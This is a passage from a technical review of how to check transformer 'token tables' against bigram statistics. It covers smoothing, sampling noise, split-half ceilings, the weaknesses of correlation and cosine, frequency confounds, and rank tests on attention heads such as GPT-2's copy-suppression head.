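where $s(a)$ is the number of different tokens that follow $a$, $r(b)$ the number of different tokens that $b$ follows, and $M$ the number of distinct pairs. "Faso" occurs 1,000 times in the example text but almost always after "Burkina", so $r(b)$ is small and "Faso" receives little probability in other rows. A method that falls back on unigram frequency would give it as much as any other token with 1,000 occurrences. Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, note that Kneser-Ney has given the lowest loss on unseen text in several datasets.

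Their own method borrows counts from tokens with similar embeddings, so the estimate for "enormous" can use counts for "big". It lowered the loss further in their experiments, some of which used GPT-2's embeddings. A reference smoothed with those embeddings would be a poor test of GPT-2's token table, because the table is computed from the same embeddings.

### One row smoothed in two ways

Suppose a token occurs 20 times in the training text, followed by A ten times, B six times and C four times, and none of the three is common overall. A token table gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, and spreads the remaining 0.10 over the rest of a 50,000-token vocabulary in proportion to overall frequency, which follows an exact Zipf's law. The last two rows below give the KL divergence for this table and for a flat distribution that gives every token a probability of 1/50,000. KL divergence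 is the extra loss, in nats, from predicting with a given distribution when tokens are drawn from the reference.

| | Raw counts | Add 0.01 to every cell | Add 2 in total, shared by overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.019 | 0.455 |
| Probability of B | 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.273 |
| Probability of C | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.182 |
| All other tokens together | 0 | 0.961 | 0.091 |
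| KL for the token table | 0.11 | 3.43 | 0.0005 |
| KL for a flat row | 9.79 | 0.21 | 8.89 |

Changing the smoothing moves the token table's score from almost perfect to very poor. It also reverses the ranking, because under add-alpha smoothing a row with no information about the text scores better than one that follows the counts closely. A rescaled Stupid Backoff reference would give the token table a score of 0.13 nats. For a token with 20 million occurrences, all these references would be almost identical.

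The KL is finite here because tokens drawn from the raw counts never form an unseen pair. Drawing tokens from the table and predicting them with the raw counts would make the KL infinite.

In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from a five-symbol alphabet in which each symbol depended on the previous two. They estimated the next-symbol probabilities from each sequence and measured the KL divergence from the true ones. Raw counts did badly on short sequences, where data is sparse. Add-alpha smoothing was the best possible method when each context had its own unrelated distribution, but it did clearly worse than mixing longer and shorter contexts when contexts with the same last symbol had similar distributions.

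Natural language is more like the second case, which favours falling back on shorter contexts. The transformers trained in the experiment also learned to smooth, so a model's predictions may differ from raw counts because the model's estimate is better. This evidence is indirect for token tables, since the models counted within a single sequence and had only 25 contexts.

A researcher should choose the smoothing method before looking at the token table, because otherwise they could pick whichever method makes the table appear to match best. Peto describes a procedure for fitting mixing weights that also works here. It divides the text into blocks, counts with one block left out, and chooses the weights that best predict the missing block. Using separate weights for common and rare row tokens gives each group the amount of smoothing it needs.

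### Sampling noise

A row with 20 occurrences is unreliable even after smoothing, because a successor with a true probability of 0.1 will be absent from 20 draws about 12% of the time.

Suppose a token has 20 equally likely successors and occurs 20 times. On average, about seven of them will be missing from the counts. A table holding the exact true probabilities would have an expected KL divergence of 0.55 nats from the raw counts, all of it due to noise in the reference. With 2,000 occurrences, the divergence would fall to 0.005 nats.

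Balasundaram and colleagues cite a general result for the opposite direction, in which the estimate predicts tokens from the true distribution. For $n$ occurrences and $d$ possible successors, the best estimator has a worst-case expected KL of about $(d-1)/2n$ when $n$ is large. With 50,000 possible successors, guaranteeing an expected KL of 0.01 nats would take about 2.5 million occurrences. The formula does not work for rare rows. For 20 occurrences it gives 1,250 nats, although the KL for a uniform guess is at most 10.8 nats. Real rows are usually easier to estimate than the worst case because a few successors hold most of the probability.

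Adding more text improves the bigram estimates slowly. Barkeshli and colleagues show that the extra loss from estimating bigrams by counting is inversely proportional to sample size, so halving that loss for a row takes twice as much text. Even then, the rarest tokens may have too few occurrences.

### The split-half ceiling

To estimate the effect of this noise without knowing the true probabilities, a researcher can split the documents at random into two halves, build a reference from each, and compare the two using the same metric as for the token table. Doing this separately for each band of token frequencies shows where the reference is reliable enough to test the table.

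The two halves agree less well than a perfect table would agree with the full reference, because each half has less data and both sides of the comparison are noisy. For correlation there is a standard correction. If the halves correlate at $r$, a perfect table would correlate with the full reference at about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

The halves differ from each other by about four times as much as a perfect table would differ from the full reference. This holds for squared error, and for KL divergence in rows with plenty of data.

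The table below applies this to tokens with 20 equally likely successors, using raw probabilities and correlating across the whole vocabulary.

| Occurrences of the row's token | Correlation between halves | Highest expected correlation for a perfect table | Expected KL for a perfect table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

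A correlation of 0.70 would be nearly perfect for tokens with 20 occurrences but a clear failure for tokens with 2,000, and we couldn't tell the two results apart without the ceiling.

Smoothing can make the ceiling misleading. Adding 0.01 to every cell makes a row with ten occurrences 98% uniform, so both halves would agree closely whatever the text contained. Scoring a simple baseline, such as the unigram distribution for every row, helps reveal this. If the baseline comes close to the ceiling in some band, the reference can't show whether the table contains anything specific to those tokens.

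The split should keep whole documents together. A rare name may occur 20 times in one article, and splitting by sentence would put parts of that article in both halves and make the halves agree too well. Duplicate documents cause the same problem, which is a reason to remove them before splitting, even if the model was trained on every copy.

The split-half ceiling accounts only for noise in the counts, so the ceiling set by the table's rank must be estimated separately. Levy and Goldberg note that singular value decomposition, the standard way to fit a table of limited rank, weights every cell equally, whereas the word2vec objective penalises errors on frequent pairs more. The low-rank fit should use the same weighting as the metric, or the two ceilings will not be comparable.

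### Counting tools and tokenisers

Counting bigrams takes one pass through the text and no special software. At 16 bytes each, 130 million distinct pairs take up about 2 gigabytes. Longer n-grams are harder to count, but Infini-gram, a search index for large corpora, returns the count of a token sequence of any length. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a successor whose index is 7% of the size of a standard one. Magnusson and colleagues counted sequences of up to six tokens in Dolma 3, the training corpus of the Olmo 3 models, and released the counts.

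Ready-made counts are only useful if they were made with the model's own tokeniser. *Counting Clues* (2025), which used infini-gram to count medical terms, warns that a leading space or a capital letter changes the tokens and therefore the count. Its two indexes, covering 2.6 trillion and 1.4 trillion tokens, use the LLaMA-2 tokeniser, so they can't be used to fill in a table for GPT-2, which has a different vocabulary.

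Counting strings of characters avoids having to choose a tokeniser, but it can overstate how often a token pair occurs. *Infini-gram mini* has this problem because it searches for exact strings. If a vocabulary has the tokens "in", "g" and "ing", the tokeniser will normally turn the string "ing" into the single token, so the pair "in" and "g" almost never occurs even though the string is very common. A reference built from string counts would give that pair a high score, and a table that correctly gave it a low score would appear wrong.

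Word counts suit comparisons between models with different tokenisers. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) uses them for this reason, and tests only words that are single tokens in every model. A full token table also has rows for word fragments, which have no word-level count. Word-level tests tend to leave out rare words, because these are more likely to be split into fragments.

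Pruning the counts can remove rare tokens without warning. Barkeshli and colleagues dropped every pair seen five times or fewer to make their experiments practical, which left 33 million pairs. This was harmless for their purpose, but it erases the entire row of any token that occurs five times or fewer, and much of the evidence for slightly more common tokens.

### Stand-in corpora and document boundaries

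The best reference comes from the text the model trained on. Michaelov and colleagues used the Pile for the Pythia models and OpenWebText for models trained on that corpus. Many developers don't publish their training text, so researchers studying their models must use a substitute. Even when the text is public, a sample of another corpus may be more convenient. Im and colleagues, for example, compared Pythia-1.4B with statistics from 100,000 samples of OpenWebText and repeated the analysis on FineWeb, another web corpus.

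A substitute corpus is probably adequate for common words, whose successors depend mostly on grammar. Rare tokens include names, code and fragments of foreign words, and what follows them depends heavily on which websites a corpus includes. Comparing two plausible substitutes gives a rough estimate of the error this introduces. If two halves of one corpus correlate at 0.9 in some frequency band, and equally large samples of two different corpora correlate at only 0.6, the choice of corpus matters more than sampling noise. A token table that correlates at 0.6 with either corpus may then match the training text as well as these corpora can show.

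Document boundaries are a smaller problem. Developers usually join documents with a special end-of-text token, and the reference should include it wherever the training text did. Leaving it out creates one false pair per document. In the larger index that *Counting Clues* used, documents average 765 tokens, so false pairs would make up about 0.13% of all pairs. Most would fall in the rows for full stops and line breaks, which have plenty of real data. The reference would also have no row for the end-of-text token, so it couldn't be used to check the model's predictions for how documents begin.

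## Correlation and cosine similarity

Correlation and cosine similarity each reduce the comparison between a table and its reference to a single number, with a maximum of 1. Both take little compute and work even when the table's scores aren't probabilities. But both can reach 1 when the table's probabilities are badly wrong. When a researcher computes them over a whole table, the rows for rare tokens may also have almost no influence on the result.

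### Definitions

Let $x$ be a list of scores from the table and $y$ the matching scores from the reference. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Pearson correlation, usually written $r$, is the cosine similarity of two lists of scores after subtracting each list's mean from its scores. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the scores' ranks within each list. All three measures range from −1 to 1.

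Suppose the reference is a row of three logits, (2, 1, 0), which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Here is how it compares with four possible rows of a token table:

| Table's scores | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman | Probability of top token | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| (16, 8, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9997 | 2.57 |
| (10, 1, 0) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.9998 | 2.27 |
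| (12, 11, 10) | 0.82 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

Doubling the reference's scores leaves all three coefficients at 1 but raises the top token's probability from 0.67 to 0.87. If the scores are eight times too large, the top token gets nearly all the probability, and the coefficients are still 1. A direct-path table for GPT2-XL would have scores roughly eight times too large if it used the scale of the raw embedding instead of the final one. These coefficients can therefore show that a table's scores have the right pattern, but not that its probabilities are right.

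The row (12, 11, 10) gives the same predictions as the reference, but their cosine is only 0.82 because the rows are not centred. With log-probabilities, not centring the rows can instead make the cosine far too high. If 50,000 tokens follow Zipf's law exactly, their unigram log-probabilities average about −12.3 across the vocabulary, with a standard deviation of about 1. A row that gives every token the same negative score would have a cosine of 0.997 with them. Centring both rows turns the cosine into a Pearson correlation and solves both problems.

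### One coefficient for the table or one for each row

A researcher can compute one coefficient over all 2.5 billion scores in the table, or compute one for each row and average the results. In the three-token example from the first section, converting the direct path's scores to log-probabilities changes no prediction. Within each row, the Pearson correlation between the scores and the log-probabilities is 1, because the conversion subtracts the same number from every score in the row. Over all nine cells, the correlation is only 0.71, because that number is 2.24 in the rows for "the" and "hot" but 0.24 in the row for "dog", and a whole-table correlation subtracts a single mean from all the rows.

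A whole-table coefficient also gives some rows much more weight than others. Write $T_a$ and $R_a$ for the rows for token $a$ in the table and the reference, and $\lVert T_a\rVert$ for the length of a row (the square root of its sum of squares). Grouping the numerator of the cosine by row gives

$$\cos(T,R) = \sum_a w_a \cos(T_a,R_a), \qquad w_a = \frac{\lVert T_a\rVert\,\lVert R_a\rVert}{\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert T_c\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert R_c\rVert^2}}$$

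If the row lengths in the table are proportional to those in the reference, $w_a$ is the row's share of the total squared length. If a row's length is also proportional to its token's frequency, as in a table of joint frequencies whose rows are equally peaked, the weight is proportional to $P(a)^2$. A token 100 times rarer than another then has one ten-thousandth of the weight. A table with only those two rows would have a cosine of 0.9998 if the common token's row matched the reference perfectly and the rarer token's row pointed in exactly the opposite direction to its reference row.

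For 50,000 tokens that follow Zipf's law exactly, the weights are:

| Rows | Average of row cosines, each row once | Average of row cosines, by occurrence | Whole-table cosine, row length proportional to frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tokens | 0.02% | 26% | 94% |
| Rarer half of the vocabulary | 50% | 6% | 0.001% |

An occurrence-weighted average gives the rarer half little weight, and the whole-table cosine gives it about 5,000 times less. A whole-table cosine of centred log-probabilities is less extreme, because their row lengths don't shrink in proportion to frequency. Computing the coefficients row by row lets the researcher choose the weighting explicitly.

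The same arithmetic applies to the output tokens within a row. With raw probabilities, a token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 250,000 times as much to the sum of squares as one with a probability of 0.001, so the coefficient mostly reflects the few most likely tokens. With log-probabilities, it mostly reflects the many unlikely tokens. Most of these never occur with the row's input token in the training text, so the result depends heavily on how the researcher smoothed the reference.

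### A cosine of 0.998 between weights and bigram counts

Im and colleagues measured the close match in their small model with a cosine over the whole table, and the rows of their predicted matrix $\bar B$ scale with token frequency. They trained the model on children's stories from the TinyStories dataset for 100 epochs (passes through the training text). At a learning rate of 0.005, the lowest cosine at any checkpoint was 0.9985 for the output matrix, 0.9992 for the value matrices (which correspond to OV tables), and 0.9995 for the attention matrices (which correspond to QK tables).

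A cosine of 0.9985 still leaves room for errors in the output matrix. Suppose the match is perfect and some rows are then set to zero. If those rows held a share $s$ of the total squared length, the cosine falls to $\sqrt{1-s}$, so a cosine of 0.9985 allows $s$ to be 0.3%. If word frequencies in the model's 3,000-word vocabulary followed Zipf's law exactly and all rows were equally peaked, every row except those of the 190 most common words could be zero. The zero rows would cover 94% of the vocabulary and about a third of the running text.

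The theorem behind the experiment has a similar gap. For an output matrix $W_O$ after $s$ training steps at learning rate $\eta$, it guarantees that

$$\lVert W_O - s\eta\bar B\rVert_F \le 3s^2\eta^2$$

This limits the total error, and the predicted row for token $a$ has a length of at most $s\eta P(a)$. The theorem therefore allows a row to be completely wrong unless $P(a)$ exceeds $3s\eta$. It also requires a learning rate of at least one over the sequence length, which is 0.005 for the 200-token sequences in the experiment. Even after one step, the bound therefore guarantees nothing about the row of a word that makes up less than 1.5% of the text. Under Zipf's law, only the seven most common words would exceed that. For a three-layer model at this learning rate, the guarantee ends after five steps, whereas 100 epochs took about 3,200. In the experiment, the match for common words therefore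 lasts much longer than the proof covers.

The rare rows may match well. If all the weights start at zero, the first step on the full training set makes every row exactly proportional to the prediction. The approximation then breaks down as the scores grow and the model's predictions move away from uniform, which should happen most slowly in rare rows. But if the weights start at small random values, those values are as large in rare rows as in common ones, so they take longer to become negligible in the rare rows. Computing row cosines separately for common and rare words could show which effect is stronger.

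Im and colleagues also trained a version with 10,000 tokens from byte-pair encoding for 10 epochs. The lowest cosine for its output matrix was 0.9979. This is little evidence that the result extends to rarer tokens, because under Zipf's law the 7,000 rarest would carry only about 0.014% of the weight in the cosine. The predicted matrices are also a weak reference for these tokens, because Im and colleagues computed them from the first batch of training text. That batch has about 410,000 tokens (2,048 sequences of 200), so the rarest tokens would occur about four times each.

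At a learning rate of 0.05, training moved the word-level model further from the prediction. All the cosines were at least 0.9 after 30 epochs and above 0.7 after 100. Over those 100 epochs, the loss fell from 8.00 to 5.35 nats. At a cosine of 0.7, the prediction accounts for about half of a matrix's squared length. Im and colleagues take these results as evidence that the prediction remains informative well beyond the early stage of training. That holds if training is measured in steps, but the model had not learned much by then. Under Zipf's law, a model that used only the frequencies of the 3,000 words would have a loss of about 5.9 nats.

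They also tested whether the matching part of each matrix matters to the model's predictions. They removed the component of a matrix that lies along its predicted direction and measured the loss again:

| Matrix changed | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| None | 5.35 |
| One attention matrix | 5.35 to 5.36 |
| One value matrix | 6.19 to 6.53 |
| Output matrix | 8.29 |

Without its predicted component, the output matrix gives worse predictions than a uniform guess, which would have a loss of 8.01, so that component is essential, at least for common words. Removing the predicted component from an attention matrix has almost no effect, even though attention matrices also match the prediction closely. A high cosine therefore doesn't show that the matching part affects the output.

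Token associations can't be read directly from the weights of Pythia-1.4B, so Im and colleagues ran each token through the model by itself and recorded its vector after every layer. From these vectors they computed a covariance matrix, which records how similar each pair of tokens is. They scaled each row of the predicted value matrix to length one, computed a second covariance matrix from those rows, and took the cosine between the two covariance matrices. They made a parallel comparison for the attention weights. Early in training, the match was strong in every layer, except for the attention weights in the first layer. It weakened later, beginning with the earlier layers.

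Scaling the predicted rows to length one removes their dependence on frequency, so rare tokens should count for much more here than in the small model. They don't necessarily count equally, because the lengths of Pythia's own vectors still affect the result. However, a covariance matrix shows only which tokens have similar rows. Shuffling the columns of a token table would change what it predicts after almost every token but would not change the similarity between any two rows. The Pythia result is therefore evidence that the model groups tokens roughly as the theory predicts, but not direct evidence that the row for a rare token gives high scores to the right next tokens.

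### Correlating surprisals in running text

A surprisal correlation uses only one cell of the table at each position in a text. A researcher looks up the surprisal that the table and the reference each assign to the token that occurred, then correlates the two lists. Each cell therefore counts as often as its token pair appears in the text, and cells whose pairs never appear don't count.

Correlation can hide a serious error. Suppose we multiply every probability in a perfect bigram table by 0.1 and give the remaining 90% of each row to tokens that never occur in the test text. Every row is now wrong about which tokens are plausible, and the surprisal of every test token rises by 2.3 nats, as does the loss, but the correlation with the true surprisals is still exactly 1.

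Rare tokens that occur have more influence on a surprisal correlation than on an average over positions, because Pearson correlation weights each position by how far its surprisal is from the mean. For 50,000 tokens under Zipf's law, the rarer half makes up 6% of positions but 16% of the variance in unigram surprisal. The ten most common tokens account for 44% of that variance. But a table can capture most of a rare token's contribution to the correlation by giving it high surprisal in every context, even if the table contains no information about when the token is likely.

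Errors can be large even when the correlation is high. If surprisals have a standard deviation of 3 nats, a correlation of 0.95 allows a typical error of 0.94 nats, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. The errors may also be concentrated in a few positions. If the table were perfect for 94% of positions, the typical error on the other 6% could be 3.8 nats, a factor of about 45. At a correlation of 0.987, the typical error on that 6% could still be 2 nats, a factor of about 7.

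### High correlations from random layers

Chang and Bergen found subnetworks whose surprisals correlated with bigram surprisals at 0.961 to 0.987 in all eight Pythia and GPT-2 models they studied. The full models' correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.74. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the model's non-embedding parameters reached a correlation of 0.959.

They chose correlation over cross-entropy because it was easier to interpret across models and required less computation, and they report that the two gave similar patterns of results. They also found the subnetworks by minimising cross-entropy with the bigram distribution, which penalises wrongly scaled scores and misplaced probability. Correlation's insensitivity to these errors therefore matters less for the subnetworks than for a table computed directly from the weights, because nothing has adjusted that table's probabilities to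 match bigrams.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the much lower correlations of the direct path alone. It reports that in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, a token's two vectors are largely orthogonal, and that the layers transform one space into the other. This is consistent with a poor direct path but doesn't establish it, because orthogonal vectors give a token a score of zero for following itself, and a good bigram table would also give most tokens a low score for that.

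Chang and Bergen also searched for bigram subnetworks in models with random weights. In one version all the weights were random, and in another they kept the trained embedding and unembedding and randomized only the layers between them.

| Correlation of best subnetwork with bigram surprisal | Fully trained | Everything random | Only the layers random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.964 | 0.787 | 0.965 |
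| Pythia 1B | 0.987 | 0.896 | 0.986 |
| GPT-2 small, retrained | 0.987 | 0.759 | 0.974 |

For Pythia 1B, random layers gave almost the same correlation as trained ones. The search can keep or delete each of about 805 million weights separately, which gives it enough freedom to find random weights that connect the trained embeddings well. A correlation of 0.987 therefore shows that some subset of the weights can produce bigram predictions from the embeddings, but not that training put a bigram table into the layers or that the full model uses one. Even the fully random Pythia 1B reached 0.896, so a correlation of 0.9 from this method would mean little.

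Other tests suggest that the weights in the bigram subnetwork matter to the trained model, which the correlation alone could not show. Deleting the bigram subnetwork from a trained model raised the loss about as much as deleting a slightly larger subnetwork chosen to preserve the model's own predictions. Deleting a random subnetwork of the same size had almost no effect. In Pythia 1B, the bigram subnetwork also shared 15.3 times as many weights with the prediction-preserving subnetwork as expected by chance.

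A token table computed by multiplying fixed matrices cannot be adjusted to fit the reference. But some common improvements allow this, including a fitted linear map, a fitted scale for each row, and a choice of which heads to include. Repeating the fitting procedure on a model with random layers shows how much of the correlation comes from the procedure.

### How much of the match is word frequency

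Any reasonable table and any reasonable reference give "the" a lower surprisal than "Faso" almost everywhere. This shared difference in token frequency alone produces a substantial correlation. A researcher can measure its effect by scoring a unigram-only baseline, a table in which every row contains the same overall token frequencies, on the same text with the same coefficient. A token table that scores no better than this baseline provides no clear evidence of information about specific token pairs.

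The word-frequency baseline can score very highly. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (Momen and Zarrieß, 2026) compared the surprisals of Pythia models with word frequencies for 15,155 words used metaphorically in English sentences. For Pythia-70M, the Spearman correlation reached 0.95 at training step 128 and later settled at around 0.60. By this measure, a table of word frequencies alone would look like an excellent description of the early checkpoint. All the test words were content words, so the correlations could be quite different for running text, which contains many function words.

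Word frequency can also make a model appear to be learning bigrams. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, the KL divergence between bigram probabilities and the models' predictions fell while the models were still learning unigram frequencies. For left-to-right models, it approached 3.86 bits, the average divergence between the bigram and unigram distributions, so the models could have reached that value without learning anything about specific word pairs. Word frequencies alone could not explain the further drop that came afterwards.

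Partial correlation removes the part of a correlation that a third variable can account for. Let $x$ be the table's surprisals, $y$ the reference's and $u$ the unigram surprisals. Then

$$r_{xy\cdot u} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xu}\,r_{yu}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xu}^2)(1-r_{yu}^2)}}$$

This equals the correlation between what remains of $x$ and $y$ after fitting a straight line from $u$ to each and subtracting it. Consider two tables that correlate equally well with bigram surprisals:

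| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with bigram surprisal | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with unigram surprisal | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between bigram and unigram surprisal | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Partial correlation | 0.25 | 0.66 |

The unigram-only baseline scores 0.75, higher than either table. Most of Table A's correlation comes from frequency. Table B contains a lot of information about specific pairs and mainly lacks the overall frequencies, which the model may supply through biases or other components. Reporting the baseline and the partial correlation together distinguishes these cases.

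*Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026) argues that controlling for unigram surprisal is meaningful only if it and the contextual surprisal come from the same distribution. For a bigram reference, this means counting single tokens in the same corpus as the bigrams, with the same tokeniser. For a model's own predictions, the paper proposes sampling text from the model and counting how often each unit appears. The source of the frequencies also made a difference in Momen and Zarrieß's results, where Pythia-70M's surprisals at step 128 correlated at 0.95 with frequencies in the text it had been trained on so far, but at 0.89 with frequencies from a general-purpose word list.

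Controlling for a poor frequency estimate removes only part of frequency's effect, which makes a table look better than it is. Suppose noise in the unigram estimates lowered their correlation with Table A from 0.80 to 0.72, and with the reference from 0.75 to 0.675. The partial correlation between Table A and the reference would then rise from 0.25 to 0.42.

### Correlations with n-grams over training

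Michaelov and colleagues measured how well the log-probabilities of more than 1,400 model checkpoints correlated with n-gram log-probabilities, for n from 1 to 5. The correlations are the same for surprisal, which is negative log-probability. In every type of model, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, followed by bigrams and then longer n-grams. As the correlations with longer n-grams rose, those with shorter ones fell, especially in larger models. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) report that the Pythia models' correlations with bigrams and trigrams peak at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training.

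The decline after the peak doesn't show that the model has lost bigram information. Chang and Bergen found that the best bigram subnetworks in Pythia 1B improved until about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's bigram correlation had peaked. The full model's correlation may have fallen only because other components began contributing more to its output.

Because n-grams of different lengths share so much frequency information, Michaelov and colleagues also fitted regressions that predicted each model's log-probabilities from unigram log-probability, 5-gram log-probability, and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context. They rescaled every variable to the same spread to make the coefficients comparable. With only two predictors, each coefficient has the same numerator as the corresponding partial correlation and therefore the same sign.

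Early in training, the unigram coefficient rose sharply while the 5-gram coefficient fell slightly below zero. Any positive correlation with 5-grams at that stage must have come from what they share with the other two measures. Later the unigram coefficient fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose, but the models still gave common words more probability than 5-grams alone would predict.

The regressions also showed that the raw correlations exaggerated the difference between two measures of similarity in meaning. One measure used word vectors trained on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and the other used vectors trained on Wikipedia. The Common Crawl measure had a much higher raw correlation with the models' log-probabilities, but it also correlated more strongly with unigram log-probability (0.67 to 0.69, against 0.34 to 0.35 for the Wikipedia measure). Most of the difference between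 the two measures disappeared once the regression included unigrams and 5-grams.

Together, the three measures explained 86% to 98% of the variance in log-probability when the unigram coefficient was at its highest. The share then fell but stayed at or above 50% in the later stages, even for the largest models. The fit was best when the models depended most on word frequency, so a high share of explained variance is not evidence that a model has learned detailed statistics of its training text.

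A high correlation is also weak evidence that two systems work in the same way. Michaelov and colleagues trained small models with three architectures, only one of them a transformer, on the same text. The models' log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more at every checkpoint from step 80 onwards. A token table that correlated with a transformer at 0.93 would therefore match its predictions about as well as a model with no attention heads does, so the correlation would be little evidence that the table describes the transformer's components.

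These results mostly concern common words, which appeared more often because Michaelov and colleagues computed the correlations on about 78,000 words, one from each sentence. They also excluded any sentence with a capitalised word after the first, which removed most names. The comparison therefore largely left out pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", where Elhage and colleagues expected the direct path to be most useful.

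## Top-k agreement and rank tests

A researcher can test whether a table links "Barack" to "Obama" by checking whether "Obama" has the highest score, or one of the ten highest, in the row for "Barack". Repeating this for every row gives the percentage of rows that pass, with rare and common input tokens counting equally. Such tests work on raw logits, without centring or rescaling, but they don't measure how far apart the scores are.

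### Definitions, chance levels and ties

The simplest measure, the top-1 match, is the share of rows in which the table and the reference put the same token first. Top-k overlap is the share of tokens that two top-k lists have in common. Given a list of pairs that should score highly, a hit ratio is the share that reach the top k. Other tests record the rank of one cell in each row, usually the diagonal cell, where the input and output tokens are the same. The cell has rank 1 if its score is the highest in the row.

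Random top-10 lists rarely overlap. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a given token falls in a random top 10 about 0.02% of the time, and two such lists share about 0.002 tokens on average. For comparisons with text, the unigram-only baseline is harder to beat than chance. Its top 10 would overlap with the text's for many input tokens, because the same common words follow many different tokens.

The way ties are ranked can determine the result. A head with no effect has a table full of zeros. If a token's rank is one plus the number of strictly higher scores, every token on the diagonal of that table ranks first, and the head gets a perfect score on a copying test. Giving tied tokens the average of the positions they occupy ranks each one 25,129th, in the middle of the vocabulary.

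Ties are especially common in the counts for rare tokens. Suppose a token occurs 12 times, followed five times by A, three times by B and once each by four other tokens. Its top 5 has room for only three of those four, and its top 10 must include four tokens that never followed it. Many programs break ties by choosing the tokens that come first in the vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding adds frequent sequences to the vocabulary first, so this rule favours common tokens, as does smoothing by overall frequency. A table can then gain overlap in the rows for rare tokens just by ranking common tokens highly. Limiting k to the ranks that the counts determine without ties, the first two in this example, avoids the problem.

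Even without ties, the counts may rank successors in the wrong order. Suppose a token's two most likely successors have true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and all others are much less likely. In 20 occurrences of the token, the second successor appears more often than the first about 21% of the time, and the two tie about 10% of the time. A perfect table would therefore fail the top-1 test in roughly a quarter of such rows. With 2,000 occurrences, the counts would almost certainly give the right order.

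### A head that suppresses repeated tokens

McDougall and colleagues applied rank tests to L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 small whose main role, they argue, is copy suppression. For example, after "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love" again because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

If the head does this for every token, the diagonal cell should be among the most negative in each row of its OV table. (The paper puts input tokens in columns, so its columns are rows here.) Using effective embeddings, McDougall and colleagues found that the diagonal cell was one of the ten most negative in 84.70% of rows and in the bottom 5% in 98.86%, compared with 0.02% and 5% expected by chance.

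The second threshold is much looser than the first because the bottom 5% of a row contains 2,513 tokens. About 7,100 diagonal cells are in the bottom 5% but not the bottom ten. In those rows, the head lowers the logits of at least ten other tokens, and possibly as many as 2,500, more than it lowers the logit of the token it attends to.

McDougall and colleagues ran a similar test on the QK table, with the unembedding vector of a predicted token on the attending side. The diagonal cell was the largest in 95.72% of rows. Because GPT-2 small's embedding and unembedding share a matrix, a head that attended to any similar vector might also pass. They therefore repeated the test with effective embeddings on both sides, and the diagonal cells ranked much lower. This second test is better evidence than a comparison with chance because it rules out a specific simpler explanation.

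In OpenWebText passages where L10H7 attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most in 78.24% of cases. This is close to the 84.70% from the vocabulary test, but the two figures measure different things. The vocabulary test counts each token once and gives the head an input containing only that token. The OpenWebText test counts a token each time the head attends strongly to it, and uses the actual residual stream as input, which also contains information from the surrounding text.

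The change in weighting alone could have made a large difference. About 7,700 tokens, or 15.30% of the vocabulary, fail the top-10 test. Under an exact Zipf's law, they would make up 1.5% of running text if they were the rarest tokens and 84% if they were the most common. Ignoring where the head tends to attend, the success rate on text could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 98.5%. Common words may fail more often, because function words have short unembedding vectors, which shrink the change in their logits and make them less likely to reach the bottom ten.

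The text figure gives little information about rare tokens. If the head attended to tokens in proportion to their frequency, it could fail on every token in the rarer half of the vocabulary and still score 94%. Scoring the table's rows on the same attended tokens, each weighted by its frequency in the sample, would show how much of the gap between 84.70% and 78.24% comes from weighting and how much from context. Splitting both figures by token frequency would show whether the head treats rare tokens differently.

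In another test, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of completions where head L10H7 had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its reduction in loss. They counted a completion as copy suppression if a repeated token was among the model's ten most confident predictions at the head's input, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. In the sample, 80% of completions qualified. They relied on an ablation test, not these percentages, to measure the head's effect across all text.

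### Measuring whether a head copies

Many attention heads do the opposite of L10H7 and raise the logit of the token they attend to. Induction heads are the best-known example. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that token's logit. This requires an OV table with high scores on the diagonal, and a common exercise is to calculate how often the diagonal cell is the largest in its row.

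A script that the programmer Mihonarium posted on GitHub in 2023 calculates this diagonal accuracy, along with a top-5 version, for a transformer with two copying heads in its second layer. The script also adds the two heads' matrices. If both heads put all their attention on the same token, their changes to the logits add up, so the sum of their tables describes the pair better than either table alone. The sum can also have a rank of up to 128, compared with at most 64 for each head.

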